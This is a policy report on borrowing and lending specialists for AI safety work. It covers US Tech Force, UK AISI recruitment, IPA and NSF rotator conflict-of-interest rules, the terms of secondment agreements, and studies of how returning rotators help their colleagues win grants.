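US Tech Force is the largest recent attempt to bring technical people into the US government for a fixed term. The Office of Personnel Management announced it on 15 December 2025 and planned to recruit about 1,000 people a year, each for one or two years. Most were to be early-career software engineers, data analysts and other specialists. About thirty companies agreed to help, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They could offer training, consider members for jobs afterwards, and nominate their own employees to join, chiefly as managers of the early-career recruits.

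The nominated employees either resign or take unpaid leave, since full-time federal staff cannot draw a company salary for the same work. Tech Force told them it expected them to keep their unvested shares, but LawAI's *US Tech Force* notes that this was not a promise. The company can suspend vesting while the person is away, and the agency's ethics office can decide that the shares conflict with a particular project. Senior managers have the most to lose if that happens, and they are the people the scheme most needs from companies.

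Tech Force comes close to a secondment for company staff who take leave and keep their shares. Young recruits straight from university have no home organisation, so for them it is an ordinary fixed-term job.

Recruitment was slower than OPM had hoped. It wanted the first people to start in spring 2026 and the full thousand by September. By May agencies had hired roughly 200 people, but only ten had started work, rising to about 60 by June. On 17 November OPM's director, Scott Kupor, gave the number at work as "just about 500", according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That was half the target, but twice as many people as the Biden administration's AI hiring drive had brought in over a year.

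Some of the delay came from how OPM designed the scheme. OPM finds and assesses the candidates, but each agency has to hire them, pay them and get them through its own security checks. An older programme for graduates, the Presidential Management Fellows, worked in a similar way, and over its last ten years about half of the finalists never got a federal job. In June the Department of Energy's chief information officer complained that bringing in new staff took too long even after Tech Force had found them. Another official publicly blamed the preference that federal hiring gives to military veterans, and the agency then temporarily put him on leave.

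Very little of this seems to have helped AI safety. Tech Force listed its projects as introducing AI into agencies, building applications, modernising data and improving online services. The list did not include testing AI models for dangerous abilities, although LawAI argued that this work would fit the programme and attract good applicants. FedScoop does not break the 500 down by type of work, so a few may be working on the security of AI systems. The Pentagon's offshoot, War Force, has a similar emphasis. *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (Tucker, 2026) describes it as a scheme for young people on two-year terms.

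Adding model testing to the list would not be enough, because company staff who kept their shares should not judge their own company's models. They could safely do other work, such as protecting a government network from AI-assisted attacks. For testing, Tech Force would do better to recruit people with no stake in the companies, many of whom agencies can already borrow under the IPA. Kupor said in November that he planned more recruitment drives for particular departments. A drive for the Department of Commerce, which contains CAISI, could include these independent testers.

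### How UK AISI found its senior staff

British departments have more freedom to borrow staff from companies than American agencies do. Civil service rules let them take someone on secondment, including from a business, for up to two years without an open competition. UK AISI nevertheless recruited most of its best-known senior people in other ways.

The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023 under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building large AI models. This condition was hard to avoid for the head of a body that would soon be testing those companies' products, but few engineers would accept it for a one-year secondment.

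Two of UK AISI's research directors came from the University of Oxford and kept their posts there, in effect holding joint appointments. Yarin Gal leads a machine learning group, and Christopher Summerfield is a professor of cognitive neuroscience. The institute got senior scientists without asking them to give up tenure, and the university kept supervisors for its doctoral students. The main risk is a financial conflict of interest, because the institute also funds academic research. A director with a university post should have no say in grants to that university.

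Most people who joined from companies resigned rather than being seconded. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become the institute's chief scientist, and Jade Leung had already left OpenAI. Neither had a job waiting at their old company, which made it easier for them to judge its models impartially. A senior job with real influence can make up for much lower pay. It is harder to attract experienced engineers to less senior jobs, because they might come for a year if they could keep their shares but would not resign.

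Other governments may still need secondments despite UK AISI's success. UK AISI started when governments had only just begun to test AI models, and it had strong support from the prime minister's office. A smaller country starting an institute now would compete with both UK AISI and AI companies for the same people. Sharing a professor with a local university would probably be its most realistic first step.

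### Exchanges between governments

National institutes have often talked about lending staff to one another. In April 2024 the British and American governments signed an agreement for their AI safety institutes to carry out at least one joint test of a model and explore exchanges of staff. Before the end of the year the institutes jointly tested new versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1, before or around their release. No exchange of staff under the agreement is publicly known.

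Britain and Canada made a similar agreement in May 2024, intended to open up secondments between them. Canada did not launch its own institute until that November, so at first it had almost no one to send. As with the American agreement, the two sides found it easier to work on a joint project than to exchange staff. The clearest result so far came in 2025, when the Canadian institute joined UK AISI and other funders in the Alignment Project, which gives grants to researchers.

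The reasons are probably practical. The IPA does not cover foreign governments, and visitors from abroad would have trouble getting access to classified material. Both institutes also had small staffs and urgent work. But NIST accepts foreign guest researchers, so an exchange limited to unclassified methods would be possible. It would be most useful after the institutes had disagreed about how to run or interpret a test, because a visitor could find out whether the difference came from the software, the instructions or the graders' judgement.

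The European Commission routinely borrows officials as "seconded national experts", who mostly come from the public administrations of member states. Universities and public research bodies can sometimes lend people, but companies generally cannot. The home organisation keeps paying the expert's salary, and the Commission adds a living allowance. A secondment initially lasts between six months and two years, and can normally be extended to a total of four. The expert must already have worked for the home organisation for a year.

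The EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for the most capable AI models, can use this scheme because it is part of the Commission. The scheme suits the office's legal jobs better than its technical ones. A national regulator can lend a lawyer who knows how to run an investigation, and will get back someone who understands how the AI Office works. Few public administrations employ people who can test a frontier model, and those that do need them at home. The office therefore has to hire most of its technical specialists directly or buy their services. Seconded experts also cannot take on management duties, so, like the IPA, the scheme does little to relieve a shortage of people who can run a team.

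### Outside money and influence

Government staff paid by an outside funder may favour that funder. In December 2022 Politico reported that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration, and linked this to influence over AI policy. The next month Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, began a review of the IPA and demanded full transparency about such arrangements. Schmidt's philanthropic organisation had already defended its support for the White House science office after an earlier article, calling the office "chronically underfunded" and saying that several non-profits had pooled their money to pay for fellowships in government.

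In 2024, a second Republican senator, Ted Cruz, suggested in letters to federal agencies that AI fellows were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders". The funders he named included Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook and the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) traced one such case. Jason Matheny, founder of the think tank CSET at Georgetown University, joined the White House in March 2021 and brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET on an IPA assignment. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021. Buchanan later helped design restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration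 to keep export controls in place.

Buchanan replied that he had followed all the legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the IPA to bring in AI experts. The documents support him on funding. They show that the government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary every month, so taxpayers rather than a donor were paying for his work.

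The rest of the case is that a donor to Buchanan's employer had invested in a company that, four years later, supported a policy Buchanan had worked on. The Washington Examiner itself acknowledges that such ties do not prove that donors dictated anything, and that donors often support people who already agree with them. It produced no evidence that Moskovitz or Anthropic had asked Buchanan for anything.

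One large donor's view of AI could still become unusually common in government without anyone giving an instruction. The donor can decide which think tanks grow, and an agency that needs an expert quickly will naturally look to a think tank that has many. Officials also tend to recruit people they know, as Matheny did. Reimbursing the salary does not remove this effect. Looking for candidates at several institutions, including some that the donor does not fund, would reduce it.

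Many AI safety non-profits that could lend a specialist to the government have received money from Coefficient Giving, so critics could describe almost any such loan as they described Buchanan's. METR, which takes no money from AI companies, would be in a stronger position than most, but a lender with no controversial donors may be hard to find.

Cui and colleagues wrote before the article about Buchanan appeared, but they answer the general objection. In their view, critics treat the IPA as a single practice when agencies use it for three different purposes: to staff an office, to fill a leadership post and to get help with a particular project. They think each purpose needs its own safeguards, and that strict rules for everyone would drive away useful experts. They conclude that "governing by assignment is vastly superior to not governing at all".

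The greatest danger in ordinary staff posts is that a specialist on loan will help award money to their own employer. In the 1990s the Defense Department put a manager from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in charge of $40.8 million of purchases, and about $11 million of it went to Livermore. The department asked for a waiver of the conflict-of-interest rules only after the manager had started work. Cui and colleagues propose the strictest checks for people who handle grants and lighter ones for those who do basic research. At CAISI, an evaluator on loan from METR might safely design a test but should not help choose which organisation gets the contract to run it.

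Filling leadership posts with borrowed specialists raises a question of democratic authority, since the Senate normally has to approve the most senior officials. In early 2021 a law professor on an IPA assignment ran the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division for several months while the Senate considered the president's nominee. Cui and colleagues propose that the head of the department personally approve any IPA assignment to a permanent post with real power. They also propose that the government publish each year the names, jobs, home organisations and pay arrangements of its senior borrowed staff. Both rules would apply to a future CAISI director on loan from a university.

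Cui and colleagues worry least about short projects, such as the part-time assignments on which outside researchers analyse the tax service's data. Agencies are often too cautious about such projects, because some of their lawyers believe that a person on an IPA assignment may not work with their home organisation at all, which makes part-time loans impossible. Cui and colleagues want OPM and the government's ethics office to correct this belief by regulation, and suggest that one agency match academics with projects across the government. However, the exemption that lets academics who are fully on leave help write general rules affecting their university does not cover part-timers.

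This is a good argument against abolishing the IPA, but a weaker response to the complaint about secrecy. Cui and colleagues themselves found that hardly any information about borrowed staff is public, and that most of what is known comes from news reports and freedom-of-information requests. Agencies once had to send every agreement to OPM, but no longer do. When federal auditors recommended in 2022 that OPM collect better data, OPM objected that the extra work would discourage agencies from using the IPA.

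An organisation that lends someone to the government can publish the person's role, the length of the loan, the source of the salary and its own main donors on the day the placement begins, without waiting for Congress or OPM to act. This would not have satisfied Senator Cruz, but it would have avoided a wait of about five years for documents about who paid Benjamin Buchanan.

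## What a secondment agreement has to settle

A home organisation that decides to lend a specialist has to agree terms with both the host and the specialist. The University of Exeter's *Contractual arrangements* requires all three to sign before any work starts.

Published templates cover the ordinary terms well. The fullest is the Civil Service's *Secondment Agreement*, a set of guidance and model contracts for British government departments. A company or non-profit could adapt most of it, but its model contract for lending civil servants out has no terms on company shares or scientific publication, so an AI organisation would have to write those itself.

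### Length, control and the way back

The University of Cambridge allows secondments of up to two years but expects most to last a year or less. British government departments normally apply the same two-year limit to people they borrow. The notice period matters as much as the end date, because either side can usually end the secondment early. Under the Civil Service model, the suggested notice is a month, or none after serious misconduct or if a conflict of interest can't be managed.

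A month's notice is too short when a small team depends on the person. The University of Dundee's *External secondment policy and procedure* states that someone who wants to return early will probably have to give three months' notice if another person is covering their job. Three months would also be a sensible minimum for a seconded supervisor, since the host would need that long to find a replacement.

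Because the home organisation remains the employer, the loan ends at once if the secondee resigns or loses their job there. A court could still decide that someone who has taken orders from a host for two years has become the host's employee. The Civil Service's model for inward secondments deals with this by letting the department dismiss the person and requiring the original employer to offer the old job back. Making the host the main employer from the start can be expensive for the secondee. The University of Oxford warns staff who move to a company on those terms that their university pension membership is likely to stop while they are away.

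The host directs the daily work, while the home organisation usually keeps control of appraisals, discipline and leave. If the two organisations' terms clash, the host's generally prevail under the New Zealand Public Service Commission's *Secondment Agreement Template*. The Civil Service model holds the secondee to the higher of the two organisations' standards of conduct. It also bars an inward secondee from working for the home organisation, apart from any exceptions the agreement lists. AI safety organisations should copy that clause, because a researcher's old team will be tempted to keep asking for help. An exception such as an afternoon a week with existing students is fine if everyone has agreed to it beforehand.

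The agreement must specify which pay costs the home organisation can bill to the host. British departments do not normally refund bonuses, and the inward model covers only basic salary, pension contributions and expenses. An AI company that lent an engineer to UK AISI on these terms would have to pay for bonuses and shares itself. The National Science Foundation (NSF) also asks the lender for a contribution, which is at least 10 per cent for a full-time loan, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *IPA case study*. Even a small contribution gives the lender some reason to check that the loan is worthwhile.

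A secondment agreement should address travel separately. E&E News' *‘Handcuffed’: NSF travel freeze threatens to drive out talent* describes how the freeze kept NSF staff, including academics on loan, from doing some of their basic duties.

In Britain the host also pays VAT on the invoice, because it is legally buying a service from the home organisation. Government Digital and Data's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2026) warns organisations considering lending staff about this. Most businesses can reclaim VAT but many charities cannot, so an AI safety charity might pay 20 per cent more than it expected. If the home organisation also wants to charge for administration, the agreement should set the amount.

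The home organisation can spend the money the host refunds on backfill, but the Civil Service model doesn't require this. The guidance suggests giving the vacant job to someone on a development programme, advertising it as a loan, or asking the host to send somebody in exchange. For a scarce specialist, the agreement could delay the start date until cover is in place.

The right to return is often weaker than secondees expect. Under the Civil Service model, the department promises only to do its best to find the secondee the same job or another at the same grade and location. The University of Exeter's *Right to return to substantive post* makes exceptions for reorganisations and for jobs that need long-term cover. On a Warwickshire County Council form, the parties tick either a return to the old job or a return to whatever vacancy exists at the time.

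Even a guarantee of the same job may not help much at a frontier AI company, where a whole team can be disbanded within a year, as OpenAI's Superalignment team was. The agreement should therefore define an equivalent job by its pay, seniority, research field and access to models.

| Term | Failure it prevents | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Length and notice | The specialist leaves before anyone can take over | The host plans work that runs past the end date |
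| Employer | Neither organisation accepts responsibility for sick pay or an injury | Each personnel office sends the secondee to the other |
| Direction of work | Two managers each expect a full week's work | The secondee still attends the old team's weekly meetings |
| Pay | The two sides disagree about what the host promised to refund | The host queries the first invoice |
| Tax and overheads | A small host runs out of money halfway through | The budget lists a salary and nothing else |
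| Backfill | Colleagues absorb the work and oppose the next loan | A month before the start, nobody has agreed to cover |
| Right to return | The specialist comes back to an unsuitable job and resigns | Three months before the end, the home manager has not arranged a meeting |

### A budget for one year

Suppose a researcher from a frontier AI company in San Francisco spends a year at a small non-profit nearby, which studies alignment and does not evaluate companies. The researcher earns $350,000, the bottom of the salary range that Anthropic advertised in March 2026. The other figures are assumed. The non-profit would normally pay $150,000 for such a job, payroll taxes and benefits add 20 per cent to any salary, and the researcher has company shares worth $200,000 due to vest during the year.

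Before shares, the researcher costs $350,000 × 1.2 = $420,000. The non-profit can afford $150,000 × 1.2 = $180,000, which leaves a gap of $240,000.

| | Company covers the gap | Foundation covers the gap | Researcher takes the lower salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit pays | $180,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| Foundation pays | $0 | $240,000 | $0 |
| Company pays in salary and on-costs | $240,000 | $0 | $0 |
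| Company shares that vest | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 (paused) |
| Salary the researcher gives up | $0 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Company money freed for backfill | $180,000 | $420,000 | $420,000 |

If the company covers the gap, it spends $440,000 including shares on someone working elsewhere, and has less than half the usual cost left for a replacement. A company might accept this for what the researcher will learn, or for its reputation. With a foundation's money, it could afford full cover. With an NSF-style contribution of 10 per cent, the company would pay $42,000 and the foundation $198,000.

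Before paying, the foundation should ask whether the non-profit could fill a permanent job at $350,000. If so, the same subsidy would be better spent on a recruit who might stay.

The third arrangement is the cheapest, but few people will give up $200,000, and those who do will tend to have savings. Unpaid leave is the simplest way to arrange it. The non-profit then employs the researcher directly, so neither organisation invoices the other. An invoice would carry VAT in Britain. If the non-profit could not reclaim it, the tax would add $36,000 to the first arrangement and, with the full cost on the invoice, $84,000 to the second.

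### Shares that vest during the loan

A company can let a researcher's shares keep vesting during the secondment or pause the vesting. With a one-year pause, someone who has two years of vesting left at the start will finish in three. The company's share plan normally decides whether vesting pauses, so the researcher needs written confirmation before leaving. US Tech Force told its recruits only that it expected them to keep their shares.

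Pausing vesting does not remove the conflict of interest, because the secondee still owns the shares that vested earlier and expects more on returning. A host that tests models should keep the secondee away from the home company's models and those of its direct competitors, since a damaging report on a rival could raise the value of the secondee's shares. The secondee may also learn things that would move share prices. The Civil Service model allows a host's rules on share dealing to bind the secondee after the loan ends, and an AI host should have such a rule, lasting at least until it has published the results.

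### Ownership, publication and secrets

Under the Civil Service model for outward secondments, the host owns whatever the secondee produces for it, and the home department has to ask for a licence to use that work. This is a sound default, but it can conflict with the secondee's existing contract. Technology companies commonly claim whatever their employees invent, so without a waiver a company might claim a monitoring tool that its engineer wrote for a non-profit.

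An evaluator seconded to a company worries about having to leave behind a testing method they have spent years improving. The agreement should list the tools the secondee brings and leave their ownership unchanged. It should also give the home organisation a permanent licence to use any general methods the secondee develops during the secondment. Anything that reveals how the host trained its model can stay with the host.

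A right to publish gives researchers little protection unless the host has a deadline for objecting. The host might have 30 days to ask the researcher to remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, after which the researcher could publish. The host should not be allowed to delay publication because the findings are embarrassing.

The Civil Service model forbids either organisation from making the secondee disclose the other's confidential information. This can be hard to follow, because a researcher who has learned that an unreleased model recognises a certain kind of test cannot forget it when designing the next test back at their home organisation. The best available answer is to define what is secret and for how long. Most facts about a model could stop being confidential when it is released, while a security flaw might stay secret until the company has fixed it. If a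 secret would still give the home organisation an unfair advantage, the secondee can work on something else for a few months.

Secondees also need permission to warn someone about a serious danger. British law overrides contract terms that prevent workers from making protected disclosures, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects company employees who assess the gravest risks. The Californian law may not cover a secondee who is employed by another organisation. The agreement should therefore give secondees an equivalent right and name a person at the host, outside the secondee's team, who will hear concerns.

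### Terms that outlast the job

Some contracts stop people from criticising a company long after they have left it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to disparage it, and that anyone who refused could lose vested shares. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. The company said it would not take back vested shares, and it released former employees from the promise unless the promise was mutual. There is no public evidence that the company has brought the terms back.

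Google DeepMind's staff in London had a similar clause in their employment contracts. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) summarised a Washington Post report that dozens of them had joined a discussion about the clause. One employee thought that even an unenforceable clause served "to basically intimidate people". Google said that new recruits would no longer face restrictions after leaving, but it did not change existing contracts, according to *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (International Business Times UK, 2026).

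Within days, Google went further when an executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticise it (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned in October over Google's military contracts, had already been speaking publicly despite the clause. The assurance is welcome but weaker than a new contract, because a later executive could withdraw it.

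A secondee might have to accept such a clause from both organisations. Cambridge tells its departments to take advice before an employee signs a host's own agreement. AI organisations could go further and state that the secondee owes the host no duty to avoid criticism and need not sign anything new on leaving.

Non-compete clauses stop people from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. If a host company put its standard clause in a secondee's joining papers, it could bar the secondee from going back to their own employer. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that DeepMind was holding some British staff to six-month non-competes, and some senior researchers to a year, while continuing to pay them. AI is advancing so fast that much of what a person knew would be out of date after a year. Google's promise to new recruits may cover non-competes as well as criticism, but existing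 staff should assume that theirs still apply.

British courts enforce a non-compete only if it protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable in scope, length and area (Ward Hadaway, *Restrictive covenants and reform*). The previous government announced a three-month limit in 2023 but never introduced it (Lewis Silkin, *Options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts*, 2025). The present government began consulting on new options in November 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) supported banning non-competes for employees paid below a salary threshold and limiting their length for those paid above it.

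One suggested earnings threshold is £125,140 (Global Workplace Insider, *Government consults on major reform of non-compete clauses*, 2025). Anthropic's London researchers earn about twice that or more, so only the proposed limit on the length of non-compete clauses would help people like them. Any change needs an Act of Parliament, and Blake Morgan expected that to take some time (*Non-compete clauses in employment contracts under review*).

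The home organisation may want its own protection against losing the secondee. The Civil Service model forbids the host from trying to recruit the secondee during the loan and for a period afterwards, such as six months, but lets it hire a secondee who answers a general advertisement. Competition authorities dislike agreements between employers not to hire each other's staff, so such a clause should cover only the people involved in the loan.

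| Term | Failure it prevents | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | The secondee loses pay unexpectedly, or judges a company they partly own | The company will not confirm the vesting dates in writing |
| Ownership | Both organisations claim the same code | The secondee keeps work in a home account |
| Publication | A finished paper never appears | The host asks for a second extension to its review |
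| Confidentiality | Secrets leak, or the secondee is afraid to discuss anything | Former colleagues ask what the host is about to release |
| Non-disparagement | The secondee stays silent about a danger | The host produces a new document in the final week |
| Non-compete | The secondee cannot go back to their own job | The joining papers contain the host's standard employment terms |

### When the host is a company under evaluation

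If METR lent a researcher to OpenAI for a year, the researcher would work on OpenAI's instructions. They would then return to an organisation that judges OpenAI's safety work, including some the researcher had done.

If OpenAI reimbursed METR for the researcher's salary, as is usual, METR would be taking money from a company it assesses, which it refuses to do. If METR or a foundation paid instead, donors would be subsidising a very rich company, and the researcher might still be lenient towards people they liked or hoped to work for.

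Control over what METR publishes matters more than who pays for the evaluation, because a company that can rewrite the conclusions can spoil an evaluation even if it paid nothing for it. The company can still fairly ask to check a draft for secrets. The agreement could let OpenAI request deletions on listed grounds within a fixed time, and require METR to mark each deletion in the published report. If the company's comments are mostly about tone, trouble is likely.

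A one-year ban on joining the host would make it harder for an evaluator to get a job there in return for a lenient report. It would also put off good candidates, because AI companies are among the best employers for them, and California courts would probably refuse to enforce it. The National Science Foundation has a less restrictive rule in *Conflicts of Interest and Standards of Ethical Conduct* (2007). Staff who are looking for a job may not handle any specific case that would affect the prospective employer. Once they start negotiating, they must also stay out of general policy matters that would affect it.

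METR could likewise require staff to report job talks with a company immediately and stop work on that company. This rule, combined with control over its own reports, would probably protect METR better than a ban on later employment, while restricting its staff less. METR should also keep a returning secondee off evaluations of the host for a year.

### The National Science Foundation's rules

NSF has long dealt with this problem, because the academics it borrows, known as rotators, come from universities that depend on its grants. Before a rotator arrives, the university names a substitute to run any of the rotator's work that NSF is funding and to deal with the agency about it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) allows rotators to continue supervising doctoral students and visiting their laboratories in their own time.

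Rotators at the National Science Foundation (NSF) cannot apply to it for new projects while they serve. They may be named in a proposal to continue earlier work, but someone else has to submit and negotiate it. They cannot take pay from an NSF grant or handle proposals from their home university. NSF's *Potentially Disqualifying Conflicts of Interest* also lists recent collaboration among the ties that bar someone from reviewing a proposal unless NSF grants a waiver. AcademicJobs reports that, from August 2026, a tie between someone's institution and any one proposal keeps that person off the whole panel.

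The National Science Foundation (NSF) places mild limits on rotators after they leave. According to its *Rotator Program*, a former rotator can apply for a grant the next day, but for a year somebody else must negotiate with the agency. The former rotator may still explain the science to NSF officials.

NSF has not always enforced these rules. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities to Strengthen Controls over Rotator Conflicts of Interest* (2015) describes a rotator who recommended funding a proposal that contained her own letter of support, written before she joined NSF. She had also missed required ethics training. A second audit, the office's *NSF Controls to Mitigate IPA Conflicts of Interest* (2017), found that rotators could click past the warning the computer system displayed on files where they had a conflict.

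The auditors also found three rotators who had submitted proposals for new work in 2014 while still at NSF. NSF funded two of the proposals, one for $783,506 on the day the rotator's term ended. NSF's lawyers regarded two of the three as continuations of earlier work. NSF declined to change its computer system because it thought rotators were very unlikely to open their own files.

When a government institute borrows an evaluator, it should block their access from the start to files on their employer's bids for its contracts. This is easier than relying on everyone to heed a warning. For example, if METR lent a researcher to CAISI, the researcher would stop leading METR's bids for CAISI contracts and have no access to the files on those bids. For a year after the loan, a METR colleague would negotiate with CAISI, but the researcher could still explain test results to CAISI's scientists.

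But CAISI is far smaller than NSF, and excluding everyone with ties to an evaluator could leave nobody competent to run a test. It would need to grant waivers more often than NSF does, and it should publish each one and explain why it was granted.

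## What returning staff pass on to their colleagues

A home organisation learns from a secondment only if the person comes back and their colleagues then do something better than before. Two studies have measured this carefully. In both, business-school researchers followed the home colleagues of academics whom American universities had lent to the National Science Foundation (NSF). NSF (2022) lists passing knowledge back to the home institution among the goals of this rotator scheme. But when GAO (2018) examined the scheme, NSF had not fully evaluated its results, partly because rotators work so closely with permanent staff that it is hard to assess them separately.

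### How to measure what a returner adds

Suppose a team published eight reports in the year before one of its members went on secondment and 14 in the year after that person returned. The team might have improved anyway, so the secondee may deserve little of the credit. If a similar team that lent nobody went from six reports to nine over the same period, about three of the first team's six extra reports probably have nothing to do with the secondment. The other three are the estimate of its effect. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two teams would have improved equally if neither had lent anyone, which nobody can check directly.

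The assumption is easier to believe if the teams were alike to begin with, so researchers often combine the method with matching. Kolympiris and colleagues sorted university departments into bins by scientific field, number of staff and average H-index, which measures how much a scientist has published and how often others cite it. For each rotator's department, they looked for departments in the same bins that had no rotator. They then matched individual scientists within those departments in a similar way and dropped anyone without a match. Matching only deals with differences that researchers can see, so two scientists with the same citation record may still differ in ambition or in how badly they need a grant.

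### Colleagues without a recent grant

Kolympiris and colleagues obtained the names of NSF's rotators through a freedom-of-information request. They selected 37 who had served for up to two years between 2004 and 2009 and whose departments published enough information about their staff. They compared 101 of the rotators' colleagues with 330 matched scientists elsewhere. None of the 431 had won NSF money in the five years before the rotator left, so the study focused on people who had something to learn about winning it. Most were experienced scientists, who on average had held a doctorate for about 22 years by the time the rotator returned.

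In the five years after the return, the rotators' colleagues raised $201,505 each from NSF on average, and the matched scientists raised $69,169. Everyone had started from zero, so the difference-in-differences is simply the gap at the end:

($201,505 − $0) − ($69,169 − $0) = $132,336

The study's statistical model also adjusts for seniority, publications, university ranking and several other factors, and it gives an effect of $138,367. The two figures are close because the matching had already made the groups similar. The standard error is large, though, and implies that the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between about $46,000 and $230,000. Other ways of choosing the comparison scientists gave estimates from $93,310 to $143,860, all but one below the main figure. The lowest came from comparing departments within the same university.

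The extra money came mainly in the second and third years after the rotator's return and peaked in the third. Rotators told the researchers that they had typically helped colleagues with the second and third funding rounds after coming home. Most people who won grants in those rounds had plenty to do and did not apply again straight away.

Rotators helped their colleagues more if they had spent longer in their department before the secondment. Each additional year added about $12,000 to a colleague's gain. Rotators had been there for 17 years on average. The estimates suggest that a rotator with less than about six years in the department would not have helped colleagues at all, but they are too imprecise to establish an exact threshold.

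Shared research topics mattered even more. The researchers listed the ten most common keywords in each scientist's papers, and each keyword a colleague shared with the rotator added more than $200,000 to the colleague's gain. Most colleagues shared none, so a few people working on closely related problems probably account for much of the average gain.

Colleagues of rotators who had been away for more than 16 months gained $244,981 each. For shorter secondments the figure was $17,825, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. All the rotators in this group stayed for between eight months and two years, so a few extra months appear to have made a very large difference. Some of this may be selection, because a rotator who is learning a lot and gets on well with NSF's staff is more likely to stay for a second year.

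Recent cuts at NSF might allow a better test, because rotators sent home early by the cuts would not have chosen when to leave. NSF (2025) planned in a memo to keep only about 70 temporary posts, including those of rotators, whereas it previously had nearly 400 rotators, according to AIP, which publishes science policy news. If many rotators did go home early because of the cuts, researchers could compare their colleagues with those of rotators who completed two years.

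### What the rotators explained

To find out how the help worked, Kolympiris and colleagues telephoned ten former rotators and 15 academics in departments that had one. Rotators had helped colleagues generate ideas, mostly by pointing them to subjects and programmes with money available. They had also shown colleagues how to frame a proposal so that reviewers would see its merits, and explained the process, such as which programme to apply to and what the instructions really meant. One recalled reading drafts and suggesting "maybe you should aim it a little different". Another offered to go through the reviewers' comments with anyone who had been turned down several times.

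Some rotators gave open seminars, but one-to-one meetings were more common. A few asked the head of department which colleagues were working on NSF's priorities and could use help. The interviewers did not mention the rotator when they asked the other academics about help from colleagues. Of the ten who had not had NSF money before, six named the rotator as a valuable source of help, and all six worked on overlapping topics. The five who already had NSF grants said they had not needed much help.

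The interviews suggest that colleagues wrote better proposals rather than more of them. One rotator thought they were already submitting as many as they could manage. The grant data fit this explanation less well. The extra $138,000 each, roughly one additional average-sized grant for every three colleagues, must have come from more grants or larger ones. Yet the researchers report that rotators had no effect on the number of grants awarded, and they doubt that the grants were larger. They checked grant size by comparing their whole sample with the NSF average, which does not show whether rotators' colleagues won larger grants than the matched scientists. Data on individual rejected proposals could settle whether colleagues submitted more proposals or better ones, but NSF does not release it.

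### New assistant professors

In *The value of insiders as mentors*, Hoenen and Kolympiris followed 210 academics who took their first post as an assistant professor in one of 64 departments with a rotator, and who worked alongside the rotator for at least a year after the rotator's return. Most had joined before the rotator came back, and 87 of them before the rotator left, so they are very unlikely to have chosen the department for its returning expert.

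The researchers used three comparison groups because no single group could rule out every other explanation. The first was academics who had joined a rotator's department but never worked there with the returned rotator, because one or the other had moved elsewhere. The second was people who had the same doctoral supervisor as the new professors, graduated at about the same time, and found jobs in departments without a rotator. The third was academics at the rotators' own universities who worked in similar departments, such as civil engineering if the rotator was an industrial engineer.

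| Comparison group | People | What it holds constant | Extra NSF money in year one | Extra NSF money in year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same department, no time with the returned rotator | 25 | The department | $92,000 | $113,000 | $205,000 |
| Same doctoral supervisor, department without a rotator | 104 | Training and, roughly, ability | $58,000 | $61,000 | $119,000 |
| Similar department at the same university | 60 | The university's policies and support | $70,000 | $88,000 | $158,000 |

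The study's headline figure of about $200,000 therefore depends on a comparison with only 25 people, and a range of roughly $120,000 to $200,000 is a fairer summary. Hoenen and Kolympiris conclude that beginners gain considerably more from a rotator than the experienced colleagues in the earlier study, who gained $138,367. But one of their alternative estimates is below that figure and another is only slightly above it, so this conclusion is uncertain. Both studies still suggest a substantial benefit, and no scientist appears in both.

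The new professors' gains were mostly in small and medium-sized grants. In the second year after the rotator's return, their chance of winning a grant of more than $50,000 was 23 percentage points higher than for the 25 people in the same-department comparison. The difference was 22 points for grants above $250,000, nine points for those above $500,000, and close to zero for those above $1 million. The researchers think rotators steer new professors towards safe choices. Another possibility is that very few of them win a million-dollar grant whatever advice they get.

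The effect faded after two years. Some comparisons still showed signs of a gain in the third year, but it had gone by the fourth and fifth. Part of the reason may be that people who have just won a grant are too busy to apply for another. The advice also seems to have gone out of date. In their second year in the job, new professors raised about $124,000 if they had joined a year before the rotator's return, about $130,000 if they joined in the same year, $70,000 if they joined a year later, and $24,000 if they joined two years later. These groups are small and their figures vary widely from year to year, but NSF changes its priorities often enough to make outdated advice a plausible explanation.

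### Knowledge or favouritism?

A returned rotator could also help colleagues by asking friends at NSF to favour them. Kolympiris and colleagues tried several ways to rule this out. They argued that favouritism should also have helped colleagues who already had NSF grants, but found no statistically significant gain for this group. This is weak evidence, because the estimated gain was about $800,000, with a margin of error wide enough to allow for a large effect or none. The researchers attributed the size of the estimate to nine scientists with more than $10 million each.

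The study also compared the research that came out of the grants, which should have been worse for rotators' colleagues if NSF had lowered its standards for them. Grants awarded in 2009 led to about six publications each for rotators' colleagues and about seven for other scientists, and the papers received almost the same number of citations. None of the colleagues in the study had shared a funded proposal or a publication with the rotator.

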